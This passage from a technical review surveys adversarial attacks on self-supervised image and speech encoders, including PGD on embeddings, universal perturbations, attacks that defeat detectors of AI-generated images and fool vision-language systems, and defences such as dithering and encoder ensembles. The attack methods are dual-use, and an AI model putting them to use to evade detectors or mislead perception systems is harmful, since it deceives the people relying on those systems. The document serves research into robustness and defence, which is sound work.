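where *J* is the table of how strongly each number in the embedding responds to each pixel, computed at *x* + δ. When δ is zero, the difference in brackets is zero, so the gradient is zero for every pixel and every encoder. PGD moves each pixel in the direction of its gradient's sign, and zero has no sign, so the search stays where it is. Without the square, the distance has a sharp point at δ = 0 and no gradient there at all. Cosine similarity doesn't help either, because an image's similarity to itself is already at its maximum of 1, where the slope is zero. An attack on a classifier's loss rarely has this problem, since that loss normally has some slope even when the classifier is right.

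To avoid a zero gradient at the start, the attacker adds random noise within the budget before the first step. Take a toy encoder with one pixel and one output number, *f*(*x*) = 3*x*. If the pixel changes by δ, the squared distance between the outputs is 9δ² and its gradient is 18δ. The gradient is 0 at δ = 0 but 0.18 at δ = 0.01, so steps from there increase δ until it reaches the budget. Starting at −0.01 leads to the opposite end, which is equally good here. With thousands of pixels, some starts can give better results than others, so an attacker may run several and keep the best.

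In the targeted form, the attacker chooses another input *t* and minimises the distance between *f*(*x* + δ) and *f*(*t*). The two embeddings usually differ at the start, so this search needs no random start. If the encoder handles several kinds of input, *t* doesn't have to be an image. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2024) applied this attack to encoders that place images, sounds and text in one space. A slight change to a picture can move its embedding close to the embedding of a text the attacker picked, and systems that label or retrieve by embedding treat the two as a match. Forging a NeuralHash match is the same kind of attack, with a 96-bit hash as the target.

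### Classification, segmentation and depth

Kowalczuk and colleagues tested how well the untargeted attack works across different tasks. They used DINO and DINOv2 encoders because SimCLR's embeddings were not good enough for tasks that involve a prediction for every pixel. They trained one linear layer per task on each frozen encoder. Classification assigns one label to the whole image, segmentation labels every pixel, and depth estimation predicts each pixel's distance from the camera.

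For comparison, Kowalczuk and colleagues also ran PGD attacks on the output of each finished task model. These require the task model's weights and the correct answers. The embedding attack requires neither, but they still adapted it to the task, changing the embedding of the whole image for classification and the embeddings of its separate patches for segmentation and depth.

The table shows results for the DINO encoder before and after fine-tuning with DeACL, a method that trains an encoder to give an attacked image nearly the same embedding as the original. Overlap is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, so a perfect score is 1. Lower scores are better for depth.

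| Task and dataset | Encoder | Clean images | Embedding attack | Attack on task output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | Original | 94% | 1% | 0% |
| | DeACL | 91% | 73% | 2% |
| Classification, STL-10 (accuracy) | Original | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| | DeACL | 97% | 83% | 23% |
| Segmentation, Cityscapes (overlap) | Original | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | DeACL | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
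| Segmentation, Pascal VOC (overlap) | Original | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| | DeACL | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Depth, NYU-Depth (error) | Original | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.79 |
| | DeACL | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.71 |

The embedding attack ruined classification and segmentation on the original encoder about as thoroughly as attacks designed for those tasks. It was weaker on depth estimation, doubling the error while the attack designed for that task tripled it.

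According to the study's abstract, robust fine-tuning, which researchers had previously tested only for classification, significantly lowers both clean and robust performance on other tasks. The results support this claim only for clean images. Fine-tuning with DeACL reduced overlap on Cityscapes by 20% and raised depth error by 11%, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only three points. But it made all three tasks more resistant to the embedding attack. It had almost no effect on resistance to attacks on the task output, apart from a modest gain on STL-10.

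Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute the near-failure to a data mismatch, because they fine-tuned the encoder on ImageNet and tested it on other datasets. STL-10 is a subset of ImageNet, which fits their explanation, but one dataset is weak evidence. The near-failure probably also has a simpler cause. DeACL trains the encoder on changes that move the embedding far in any direction, but an attacker who knows the classifier can succeed with a small move that crosses the boundary between two classes.

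### AdvEncoder: one pattern for all images

The attacks above run a new search for each image. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvEncoder, which instead produces a single universal perturbation. The attacker has the encoder but not its training data or the downstream data, and does not know the task. The attacker uses an unrelated collection of images in place of the missing data.

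AdvEncoder trains a second network, the generator, which turns a fixed block of random noise into a pattern. Because its input never changes, the finished generator always yields the same pattern. The generator learns by minimising

$$L_G = \alpha L_{\text{adv}} + \beta L_{\text{hfc}} + \lambda L_{\text{q}}$$

where α, β and λ set how much each term counts.

*L*_adv is the logarithm of a fraction. The numerator is the similarity between an altered image and its original, and the denominator contains the similarities between the altered image and other images. SimCLR's contrastive loss is minus the logarithm of nearly the same fraction, so AdvEncoder runs something like contrastive training in reverse, with the encoder fixed and the pattern changing. *L*_q is the size of the change in pixels, which keeps the pattern faint. The change also has a hard size limit.

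*L*_hfc rewards changes to an image's high-frequency component, meaning its fine texture. Zhou and colleagues added it because an embedding can move far and still end up among embeddings of the same class. Fine-tuning the model also shifts the class boundaries, so an image that had just crossed one may end up back on the right side. Neural networks rely heavily on texture, so altering it gives the attacker some of the guidance that labels would otherwise provide.

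The generator can also make a patch, a small visible square that replaces part of the image. A patch is easier to notice, but someone could print it and stick it on an object.

Zhou and colleagues attacked encoders from 14 training methods, including SimCLR, BYOL and DINO. One of the methods, SupCon, uses labels. All the encoders were small 18-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For those trained on CIFAR-10, the attack's average success rate over eight combinations of stand-in and downstream data ranged from 61.0% for a version of MoCo to 88.4% for SupCon. SimCLR's average was 66.7% and DINO's was 82.0%.

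Success rates vary widely around these averages. With CIFAR-10 as the stand-in, the pattern for the SimCLR encoder succeeded on 69.3% of traffic signs but only 30.1% of STL-10 images. Switching the stand-in to ImageNet raised the STL-10 rate to 58.6% for SimCLR but lowered it from 45.3% to 36.9% for SwAV. An attacker who can't test the pattern on the real target therefore has little basis for choosing a stand-in.

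Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) later reran AdvEncoder on 11 of these methods with a budget of 10/255 in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*. For encoders trained on CIFAR-10, average accuracy fell from 93.3% to 22.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.2% to 17.2% on traffic signs, but only from 82.6% to 52.0% on STL-10. A different group thus reproduced both the attack's effectiveness and its relative weakness on STL-10.

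### Attention, captions and fake-image detectors

More recent attacks also target the encoder's internal workings. In a vision transformer, the attention map records how strongly each image patch draws on every other patch. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) look for an image change that makes the last layer's map as different as possible from the original. They multiply the two maps entry by entry, add up the products, and minimise the sum, so patches that drew strongly on each other before the attack stop doing so. A second term moves the image's embedding away from the original.

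For classification, disturbing the embedding is more effective than disturbing attention. With a perturbation budget of only 2/255, changing the embedding alone fooled one vision transformer on 97.9% of images, disturbing attention alone fooled it on 86.4%, and doing both fooled it on 98.4%. PGD with access to the labels reached 99.9%.

For captioning, by contrast, Silva and colleagues found that disturbing attention did more damage than moving the embedding. They used CLIP's image encoder to alter photographs, then gave them to BLIP-2, a captioning system. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, a standard score for similarity to human captions fell from 1.29 to 0.19 when they moved only the embedding, and to 0.08 when they disturbed only attention.

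Silva and colleagues also report an advantage for attacking attention on depth and segmentation, but this is less convincing. Their attention attack raised the depth error to 1.50 and 1.35 on two DINOv2 encoders. Kowalczuk and colleagues had reached 1.54 and 1.29 on the same encoders, data and budget by moving only the embeddings of separate patches. Targeting separate patches may account for most of the advantage that Silva and colleagues attribute to attention.

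Systems that combine an image encoder with a language model have the same weakness. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked PaliGemma, which answers questions about images. They altered each image only to push the encoder's output away from its original value, with a perturbation budget of 3/255, and used neither the question nor the language model. Accuracy fell from 95.9% to 71.0% on yes/no questions and from 72.7% to 32.4% on questions with a number as the answer. The yes/no drop is worse than it looks because guessing would get roughly half of those questions right.

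These attacks assume that the attacker has the encoder the target model uses. Silva and colleagues altered images using one CLIP encoder and tested them on other vision-language models, where the images rarely succeeded. When the task was to rank the correct caption first, their combined attack worked on 2.4% of images against ALBEF and 6.4% against a CLIP model with a convolutional encoder. Attacks that also altered the text did somewhat better, but none exceeded 16%.

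Attacks on detectors of AI-generated images show how much an attacker can do knowing only the encoder. Many detectors combine a frozen public encoder with a small classifier trained to separate real images from fake ones. *Backbone is All You Need* (Musso, Battocchio and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows which encoder a detector uses but not its classifier. The attacker trains a substitute classifier on the same encoder to pull real images towards CLIP's embedding of the sentence "The image is real" and fake ones towards its embedding of "The image is fake". The attacker then uses PGD, with a budget of 8/255, to move an image towards the wrong sentence.

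| Encoder in the detector | Embedding attack | With substitute classifier | With the real classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Swin | 51% | 99% | 100% |
| DINOv2 | 28% | 56% | 62% |

The figures are attack success rates on images that the detector had classified correctly. Moving the embedding away from its original position succeeded at most half the time. This may be because such a move mostly changes what the image appears to show, and a detector of fakes doesn't depend on whether that is a dog or a lorry. The substitute classifier provides a direction that does affect the detector's output. In this test Musso and colleagues trained it on the same data as the detectors, which favours the attacker.

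DINOv2 held up better than CLIP and Swin, but the attack still reduced its detector's AUC from 0.83 to 0.49, which is no better than chance. An AUC of 0.83 means that the detector ranked a random fake image as more suspicious than a random real one 83% of the time. Musso and colleagues suggest that DINOv2's training makes it encode the structure of objects and leaves fewer steep gradients for an attacker to follow, but they didn't test this. The resistance doesn't extend to ordinary classification. Kowalczuk and colleagues reduced DINOv2's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with the same budget, though they used 20 search steps and Musso and colleagues used 14.

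### Dithering the input

A defender can process each image before it reaches the encoder, without changing the encoder's weights. This is useful in a system like PaliGemma, where retraining the image encoder could leave it mismatched with the language model. Belousov and colleagues tried Floyd–Steinberg dithering, an old technique for printing pictures with few colours.

Dithering goes through the image pixel by pixel, rounds each colour value to the nearest of *K* levels, and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels it hasn't reached yet. With *K* = 3, the levels are 0, 127.5 and 255. A value of 100 becomes 127.5, and the neighbours share an error of −27.5. If an attacker has raised the value to 103, it still becomes 127.5, but the neighbours share −24.5. This spreads the attacker's change of 3 over other pixels, where it no longer forms the pattern the attacker designed. A blur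 then smooths out the dots that dithering produces.

The number of levels must be high enough to preserve the picture but low enough to remove the attack. With *K* = 20 and no blur, accuracy under the strongest attack, SIA, was 0.7%, hardly better than with no defence. SIA averages its gradients over many randomly shifted, rotated and resized copies of the image so that the change survives processing. The next table gives results for a small DINOv2 encoder with *K* = 3, all at a budget of 3/255.

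| Task | No defence: clean / attacked | Blur only: clean / attacked | Dithering and blur: clean / attacked | Dithering and blur: attacker knows of dithering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (accuracy) | 94.9% / 0.4% | 90.8% / 69.7% | 90.8% / 79.6% | 77.3% |
| Segmentation (overlap) | 79.3% / 21.3% | 71.2% / 57.5% | 72.1% / 64.6% | 63.2% |
| Depth (error) | 0.55 / 4.11 | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.68 / 0.80 | 0.79 |
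| Retrieval (mean precision) | 84.5% / 0.6% | 82.1% / 75.1% | 77.1% / 71.7% | 70.8% |

Blur alone provides most of the protection. Adding dithering raises accuracy on attacked images by about ten points but makes retrieval worse than with blur alone. Against ordinary PGD, the two defenses are practically equal, with accuracies of 89.0% and 88.6%.

The last column matters most because attackers can adapt to a defence they know about. Rounding gives no useful gradient, since a tiny change in a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. Belousov and colleagues therefore let the attacker round the image during the search and compute gradients as if the rounding had not happened. Accuracy fell by only 2.2 points.

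That result is weaker than it appears. The attacker, as Belousov and colleagues describe it, imitated the rounding but not the blur, although blur has an exact gradient and would have been easier to include. The search also appears to have worked poorly. When the attacker rounded the image at every step, even an undefended model kept 91.6% accuracy, compared with 0.4% under the normal attack. On depth, the attacker who knew of the defence did slightly worse than the one who didn't. The budget of 3/255 was also less than half of what most of the other studies allowed.

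With *K* = 3 and no blur, the defence raised PaliGemma's accuracy on questions with numerical answers from 32.4% to 55.9% under the strongest attack, but lowered it from 72.7% to 62.9% on clean images.

### Adding more encoders

ZePAD, the defence that Lei and colleagues propose, combines three encoders. Two are public ones, which the defender fine-tunes on attacked images, so their weights do change. The defender trains the third from scratch on clean images from their own task. Each encoder gets its own classifier, and ZePAD takes a weighted average of the three outputs. If *m* is the highest class probability that a classifier gives, its weight is proportional to

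$$c = m\, e^{3(m-0.5)}$$

If the three highest probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the values of *c* are about 2.99, 0.81 and 0.50, so the most confident classifier gets 70% of the weight. This weighting is based on the idea that a network is more confident on the kind of images it was trained on. The third encoder should therefore get most of the weight on clean images, and the other two should get most of it on attacked ones.

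In the main test, the attacker used AdvEncoder with one of the two public encoders. ZePAD raised average accuracy on attacked images from 22.4% to 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 13.1% to 87.0% on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos.

Much of this gain comes from having several encoders. In one experiment with DINO on photographs of animals, accuracy under attack was 35.5% with a single encoder. Using three encoders raised it to 59.4%, and adding training on attacked images raised it to 74.7%. The benefit of several encoders agrees with Silva and colleagues' finding that a pattern made for one encoder often has little effect on another. The confidence formula contributes less. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 75.8% with plain averaging and 77.7% with the formula.

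The "zero-sacrifice" in the title refers to accuracy on clean images, but the comparison overstates ZePAD's advantage. On clean SVHN images, average accuracy rose from 66.4% to 94.6%, but the baseline encoder was trained on CIFAR-10, which has no house numbers, while ZePAD included a new encoder trained on SVHN. When the baseline already suited the task, accuracy sometimes fell. In a test on CIFAR-10 with ten different pairs of public encoders, clean accuracy fell by 1.9 points on average and by 6.3 in the worst case. Running ZePAD adds moderate overhead, with about 30% more time per image and a little over twice the memory.

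Lei and colleagues call their hardest test "white-box", which normally means the attacker knows everything. Their attacker had both public encoders and the data used to train them, and accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images was still 80.1%. But the attacker did not have the third encoder, the three classifiers or the rule that combines them. Lei and colleagues report no attack that computes its gradients through the complete system. Such an attack would not need the kind of approximation that dithering requires, because every step from the pixels to ZePAD's weighted average has a usable gradient.

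## Are self-supervised encoders easier to fool than supervised ones? Two studies that disagree

Successful attacks on SimCLR, DINO and CLIP do not show that training without labels makes an encoder more fragile, because adversarial examples also fool supervised networks. Two studies compared the two kinds of training directly. In 2022, Gupta and colleagues concluded that contrastive training makes encoders easier to fool, while in 2025, Çağatan and colleagues concluded that self-supervised encoders generally resist attacks better than a supervised one. But when both groups ran the same simple attack on the same kinds of network, they measured almost the same accuracies.

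An earlier, more optimistic view came from *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2019), which instead kept the labels and added a self-supervised task. The network classified CIFAR-10 images while a second output predicted whether each image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The idea was that a network can recognise a zebra by its stripes alone, but needs its shape to tell which way up it is.

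Hendrycks and colleagues also used adversarial training, so the network learned both tasks from attacked images. At a budget of 8/255, adding the rotation task raised accuracy under PGD from 44.8% to 50.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 84.2% to 83.5%. A normally trained network scored 0% under the same attack. Most of the protection therefore came from adversarial training with labels, and the experiment provides little evidence about encoders trained without them. The benefit of the rotation task may also depend on the setting. Hendrycks and colleagues saw it grow with the budget, but *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness* (2021) reports that an added self-supervised loss helps at small budgets and can hurt at larger ones.

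### The false-negative argument

Gupta and colleagues start from the fact that some of SimCLR's negative pairs show the same class, such as two dogs. They call these false negative pairs. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally large classes, about one negative pair in ten is false. Pushing every image's embedding away from every other's spreads the embeddings evenly over the sphere, as Wang and Isola showed. Supervised training only needs to separate different classes, so it can pack each class tightly and leave wide gaps between classes.

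Gupta and colleagues consider the ratio of the average distance between classes to the average distance within them. In supervised training, images of one class can keep moving closer together, so this ratio can in principle grow without limit. In contrastive training without labels, each image keeps its own share of the sphere, so the ratio stays finite. The argument is a sketch more than a proof, because it treats areas on the sphere as distances, and real supervised networks never pack a class into a single point.

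The last step is that images in loosely packed classes lie closer to a class boundary, so a smaller change to the image is enough to push them across. This leaves out how far a given change to the image moves the embedding. Suppose an embedding lies at distance *m* from the nearest boundary, and the encoder moves embeddings by at most *L* times the size of the change δ in the image. Then a successful attack needs

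$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{m}{L}$$

If an encoder has a margin of 0.6 and an *L* of 6, the attacker must change the input by at least 0.1. With a margin of 0.3 and an *L* of 2, the minimum change is 0.15. An encoder with narrower gaps between classes can therefore still be harder to fool.

Some evidence suggests that self-supervised embeddings do move less under attack. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, trained a model to generate images from embeddings so they could see what an embedding contains. From these images, they concluded that supervised embeddings are more susceptible to small attacks. That judgment was visual, but Mehlman and Narayanan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning Features*, also found features from contrastive training more resistant than supervised ones.

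The first step also has a gap, because the proof of uniformity applies to the output of SimCLR's projection head, not to the embeddings a classifier later uses. Bordes and colleagues found that the two differ a lot. The head's output changes little when an image is cropped or its colours are altered, while the encoder's embeddings still contain information about those changes. So the argument needs experimental support.

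### Tests on small images, ImageNet and video

In their most controlled test, Gupta and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 in three ways. The first used labels and cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The second used labels and a contrastive loss, with images of the same class as positive pairs. The third used a contrastive loss without labels. They trained each network for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) with nearly the same image alterations, and averaged the results over five runs.

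| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, total change 0.25 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, cross-entropy | 95.4% | 29.6% (down 69%) | 15.7% (down 84%) | 18.6% (down 81%) |
| Labels, contrastive | 95.5% | 38.8% (down 59%) | 18.4% (down 81%) | 24.3% (down 75%) |
| No labels, contrastive | 92.7% | 26.8% (down 71%) | 8.3% (down 91%) | 13.7% (down 85%) |

The figures in brackets are relative drops. The PGD budget of 0.25 limits the length of the whole perturbation, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, so it is not comparable with 8/255.

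The network trained without labels did worst on every attack, including in absolute accuracy. Its ratio of between-class to within-class distance was 1.19, against 1.98 for the supervised contrastive network, as the argument predicts. It trailed the ordinary supervised network by much less than it trailed the supervised contrastive one, and by almost nothing under FGSM at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the supervised contrastive network lost more accuracy than the cross-entropy one in five of six tests, so its advantage did not carry over. The network trained without labels was still the weakest, with a drop of 94% under the same PGD attack.

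On ImageNet, Gupta and colleagues tested networks that others had trained. Under PGD at 0.25/255, a quarter of one pixel step, the supervised ResNet-50 lost 63% of its accuracy. SimCLR and SwAV each lost 84%, but BYOL lost only 56%. This fits the argument fairly well, since BYOL uses no negatives. SwAV uses none either, but it sorts images into equally large clusters, which spreads them out as negatives do. The finding therefore concerns certain contrastive and clustering methods, not self-supervised learning as a whole.

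They found a larger gap on video, where they tested an 18-layer network on UCF101, a collection of clips of human actions. On clean clips, a contrastive method called TCLR reached 75.5% accuracy, compared with 59.4% for supervised training. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, accuracy fell to 4.0% for TCLR and 12.6% for the supervised network. The absolute and relative measures agree here, so the result doesn't depend on which one is used.

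### Removing the false negatives

If false negatives cause the weakness, removing them should help. Without labels, nobody knows which negatives are false, so Gupta and colleagues drop any negative whose embedding is too similar to that of the image it is paired with. The similarity threshold starts at 0.99, because early embeddings are unreliable, and falls gradually to 0.7 during training.

On CIFAR-10, this raised SimCLR's accuracy under FGSM at 16/255 from 13.4% to 24.9%, compared with 31.8% for the supervised contrastive network. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 13.7% to 19.3%, compared with 24.3% for the supervised network. Its clean accuracy rose slightly, from 92.7% to 93.5%. Two earlier ways of removing false negatives raised clean accuracy more, to about 95%, but improved robustness less.

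This is the best evidence for the argument, because the change affects only which images count as negatives. It does not show that false negatives matter equally on every dataset. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so only about one in a thousand of its negatives is false. However, false negatives tend to resemble the image they are compared with, which gives them more weight in the loss. Gupta and colleagues tested the basic remedy on CIFAR-10 but did not report the same experiment for ImageNet.

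### Eight networks and 34 attacks

Çağatan and colleagues compared seven self-supervised ResNet-50 networks with the PyTorch library's standard supervised one, all trained on ImageNet. They ran 34 attacks, counting variants. Eighteen compute a separate change for each image, and sixteen each apply a single universal perturbation to all images.

| Network | Drop, all attacks | Drop, per-image attacks | Drop, universal perturbations | Accuracy left, all attacks |
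|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 46% | 54% | 36% | 40.5% |
| BYOL | 48% | 56% | 39% | 38.9% |
| VICReg | 48% | 54% | 42% | 37.0% |
| Barlow Twins | 49% | 54% | 43% | 36.5% |
| SimCLR | 53% | 61% | 44% | 32.1% |
| DINO | 55% | 64% | 44% | 34.2% |
| Supervised | 55% | 59% | 50% | 34.5% |
| SwAV | 57% | 63% | 50% | 32.6% |

In Çağatan and colleagues' ImageNet table, four self-supervised networks are clearly more robust than the supervised one, but DINO ties with it and SwAV does worse. These results don't support their claim that self-supervised models are "consistently" more robust. On per-image attacks, the supervised network ranks in the middle. Its poor average comes mainly from universal perturbations, where it ties with SwAV for last place.

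Under attack, SimCLR's accuracy drops from 68.9% to 32.1%, a relative drop of 53%, while the supervised network's accuracy drops from 76.1% to 34.5%, a relative drop of 55%. SimCLR therefore looks slightly more robust when measured by relative drop, although it classifies fewer images correctly both before and after the attacks.

The results count against a simple rule that negatives make an encoder fragile. MoCoV3, which has a contrastive loss with negatives, did best, while the ResNet-50 trained with DINO, which has no negatives, had the largest drop under per-image attacks. Çağatan and colleagues measured distances between and within classes for CIFAR-10 and found no meaningful correlation with robustness. This contradicts the step in the false-negative argument that links those distances to robustness, at least as an explanation that works across different training methods. The argument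 may still hold for SimCLR with and without its false negatives, because far less else differs between those two versions.

They had more success with a measure of the classifier, a ratio that compares how much an attack turns the classifier's outputs with how much it turns the embedding. For linear probes, networks with a higher ratio tended to lose more accuracy under FGSM. However, each regression fits two such ratios to only eight networks, so chance could explain a good part of the result.

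### The same measurements, read differently

Both studies attacked BYOL, SimCLR, SwAV and supervised ResNet-50s with the same budgets. The table gives accuracy under attack at 0.25/255, with 40 steps for PGD.

| Network | FGSM, Gupta and colleagues | FGSM, Çağatan and colleagues | PGD, Gupta and colleagues | PGD, Çağatan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 39.4% | 39.4% | 32.6% | 39.8% |
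| Supervised | 38.2% | 38.8% | 28.2% | 35.4% |
| SimCLR | 24.3% | 24.3% | 10.9% | 26.8% |
| SwAV | 23.4% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 26.7% |

The FGSM figures are nearly identical. Both groups find BYOL slightly ahead of the supervised network, with SimCLR and SwAV far behind. The PGD figures differ, but BYOL and the supervised network still rank highest. On this evidence, the 2025 results confirm the earlier ones for the networks the two studies share, and the disagreement comes from what each group added.

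The later study's PGD attack probably underestimates the damage possible at this budget. Forty PGD steps left SimCLR with 26.8%, while a single FGSM step left it with 24.3%, and a well-tuned PGD attack should do at least as much damage as one FGSM step. Not all of the study's PGD tests have this problem. When the length of the whole change was limited to 0.5, PGD did more damage than in the earlier study.

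Averaging 34 attacks also hides large differences between them. One attack, which changes a single pixel, left the supervised network at 73.3%, barely below its clean accuracy, while two others reduced all eight networks to practically zero, so these three attacks do little to distinguish the networks. Nine of the sixteen universal results come from three methods that each appear in three versions. A different choice of attacks could easily change the order of networks that are two or three points apart.

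The perturbation budget can also reverse a comparison. Gupta and colleagues tested vision transformers under PGD. At 0.25/255, DINO kept 58.0% accuracy and a supervised transformer kept 59.6%, though DINO's drop relative to its clean accuracy was slightly smaller. At 1/255, DINO kept 14.1% and the supervised transformer kept 27.5%.

Neither group's ImageNet comparison isolates the effect of labels. Both groups downloaded pretrained networks, which differ in image augmentations, batch size and training length as well as in the loss. Only Gupta and colleagues held most of these fixed, in their CIFAR experiments.

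Çağatan and colleagues tried to estimate some of these effects separately. Training BYOL without colour distortion increased its drop from 56% to 60% under per-image attacks and from 39% to 46% under universal perturbations. Longer training made little difference. MoCoV3's average drop was 48% after 100 epochs and 46% after 1,000, and SwAV's was 60% after 100 epochs and 57% after 800. Training length alone therefore seems unlikely to explain why the two studies disagree.

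### Architecture and the projection head

The two groups reached different views of MoCoV3 mainly because they compared different versions of it with a supervised network. Gupta and colleagues tested only the vision transformer, which kept 46.7% accuracy under FGSM at 0.25/255, well below the 61.4% of a supervised transformer. Çağatan and colleagues also measured 46.7% for this transformer but had no supervised transformer to compare it with. They instead compared the ResNet-50 version, which kept 42.7%, with a supervised ResNet-50, which kept 38.8%.

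So the same training method can do worse or better than supervised training, depending on the network it trains. DINO does better with the larger transformer (an average drop of 42%) than with the ResNet-50 (55%), while MoCoV3 does worse with the larger transformer (51%) than with the ResNet-50 (46%). The larger transformers have about four times as many weights, so the networks differ in size as well as type, but the extra weights did not help MoCoV3.

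The three versions of MoCo suggest that components used only in training can also affect robustness. The original lost 71% of its accuracy on average, MoCoV2 lost 52% and MoCoV3 lost 46%. MoCoV2 added stronger image alterations and a projection head with several layers. It lost 39% of its accuracy under universal perturbations, compared with 77% for the original, but under per-image attacks it lost 64%, almost as much as the original's 66%. MoCoV3 removed the queue of old embeddings, added a prediction head like BYOL's and used larger batches. It lost 54% under per-image attacks.

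Çağatan and colleagues mainly credit the two heads. That is plausible, because a head can discard detail in place of the encoder, as Bordes and colleagues observed. But several things changed between MoCo versions, and nobody in these studies trained MoCo with and without each head while keeping everything else the same.

### Freezing or fine-tuning the encoder

An encoder's robustness can depend as much on how it is used as on how it was trained. Çağatan and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers built on the eight ImageNet networks, using FGSM at 0.25/255. With a linear probe on a frozen encoder, the supervised network's accuracy fell the least, by 53%, compared with 58% for SimCLR and 79% for SwAV. After fine-tuning, its accuracy fell the most, by 35%, while SwAV's fell the least, by 17%.

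Neither ranking holds generally. On CIFAR-100, the supervised network was again the most robust with a linear probe, but after fine-tuning it came third of eight, with a drop of 28%. The ranking also depends on the attack. When drops were averaged over all attacks instead of taken from FGSM alone, the supervised linear probe on CIFAR-10 had the second-largest drop, at 72%, mainly because of universal perturbations. Across all linear-probe datasets, the average drop was 60% for the supervised network and 51% for MoCoV3.

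If an encoder stays frozen, its ImageNet results give some indication of how vulnerable it will be on other datasets. The networks that lost the most accuracy under attack on ImageNet also tended to lose the most with a linear probe on other datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. After fine-tuning, the correlation was still 0.88 for universal perturbations but only 0.12 for per-image attacks. Eight networks are too few for precise correlations, but the difference is large enough that anyone who fine-tunes an encoder should test the finished model again.

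For tasks other than classification, the choice between supervised and self-supervised training mattered less. With frozen encoders, segmentation on Pascal VOC got worse by 73–76% for the self-supervised networks and by 78% for the supervised one. On Cityscapes, the supervised network had the smallest drop, 74% against 75–84% for the others. The order also varied by dataset in object detection. The supervised network ranked in the middle on a pedestrian dataset but had the largest drop on COCO, a larger collection of everyday scenes, at 67% against 50–60% for the others.

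### Which claims survive

The title of the 2022 paper, *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, is too general, because a contrastive ResNet-50, MoCoV3, was more robust than the supervised one. But in both studies, SimCLR and SwAV were weaker than a supervised ResNet-50 under small per-image attacks on ImageNet, and false negatives probably explain part of SimCLR's weakness on CIFAR-10. The evidence supports only a narrower version of Çağatan and colleagues' claim, that several self-supervised methods are more robust than one particular supervised ResNet-50 in classification, especially against universal perturbations.

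All these differences are small compared with the weakness the networks share. At a budget of 1/255, PGD reduced all eight ResNet-50s to less than 2% accuracy. In Gupta and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, PGD at 8/255 reduced both the supervised and the self-supervised network to 0%. Neither kind of ordinary training protects a network against an attacker who has the model.

Both studies also leave out the encoders people now download most, such as CLIP, DINOv2 and masked autoencoders. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) does cover CLIP and DINOv2, but it measures how they respond to ordinary edits such as JPEG compression, not to attacks. A fair comparison would be hard anyway, because CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images and DINOv2 on 142 million unlabelled ones, while the supervised network in these studies was trained on 1.28 million images.

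### Speech recognition: attacks that carry over

In speech recognition, self-supervised training has a clearer drawback, but it involves attackers who don't have the target model. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) studies systems that learn first from unlabelled recordings and then from recordings with transcripts. The attacker adds faint noise to a recording so that the system transcribes it as a sentence the attacker chose. Earlier work had found that noise made for one large speech recogniser almost never worked on another, even when both had been trained identically.

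Olivier and colleagues computed noise for 85 recordings using two pretrained models, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, and used a third model to decide when to stop the search. The speech had about 1,000 times the energy of the noise. They tested the noisy recordings on 12 other models and measured success as one minus the word error rate against the attacker's target sentence, so 100% means a perfect match.

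Success ranged from 50% to 81% on the six models pretrained on similar recordings, and was about 20% on the two pretrained on other or additional data. It was 6–8% on the four models without self-supervised pretraining. The noise still garbled the speech for those four but could not make them write the chosen sentence.

These 12 models differ in other ways too, so Olivier and colleagues also trained Wav2Vec2 models from scratch with transcripts only. These made more mistakes than the usual pretrained models, which could have distorted the comparison, so the researchers included a pretrained model fine-tuned on just ten hours of transcribed speech. Its word error rate was 11.1%, close to the 11.3% of a model trained from scratch on 960 hours. With noise computed on two larger pretrained models, the pretrained model's transcripts matched about 43% of the target characters, but those of the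 model trained from scratch matched only 7–11%. Two random sentences match on 15–20% of characters, so the attack on the model trained from scratch failed.

The advantage of training from scratch disappears when the attacker has direct access to the model. When Olivier and colleagues computed the noise on the model they were attacking, they matched more than 99% of the target characters on both models trained from scratch. Pretraining made different models fail in the same way, rather than making each one easier to fool with direct access.

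Their explanation is that an attack can force a model to output a whole sentence only if the two models rely on many of the same features of the sound, and that self-supervised pretraining encourages this overlap. If so, keeping a speech model's weights secret offers less protection when a similar pretrained model is public. The result doesn't carry over directly to images, where attacks made on one CLIP encoder rarely worked on other vision-language models.

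## Adversarial training without labels, from SimCLR to CLIP

Adversarial training gives a network some of the protection that ordinary training lacks, by attacking it throughout training and adjusting the weights to correct its mistakes. In the supervised form, a network *f* with weights θ solves

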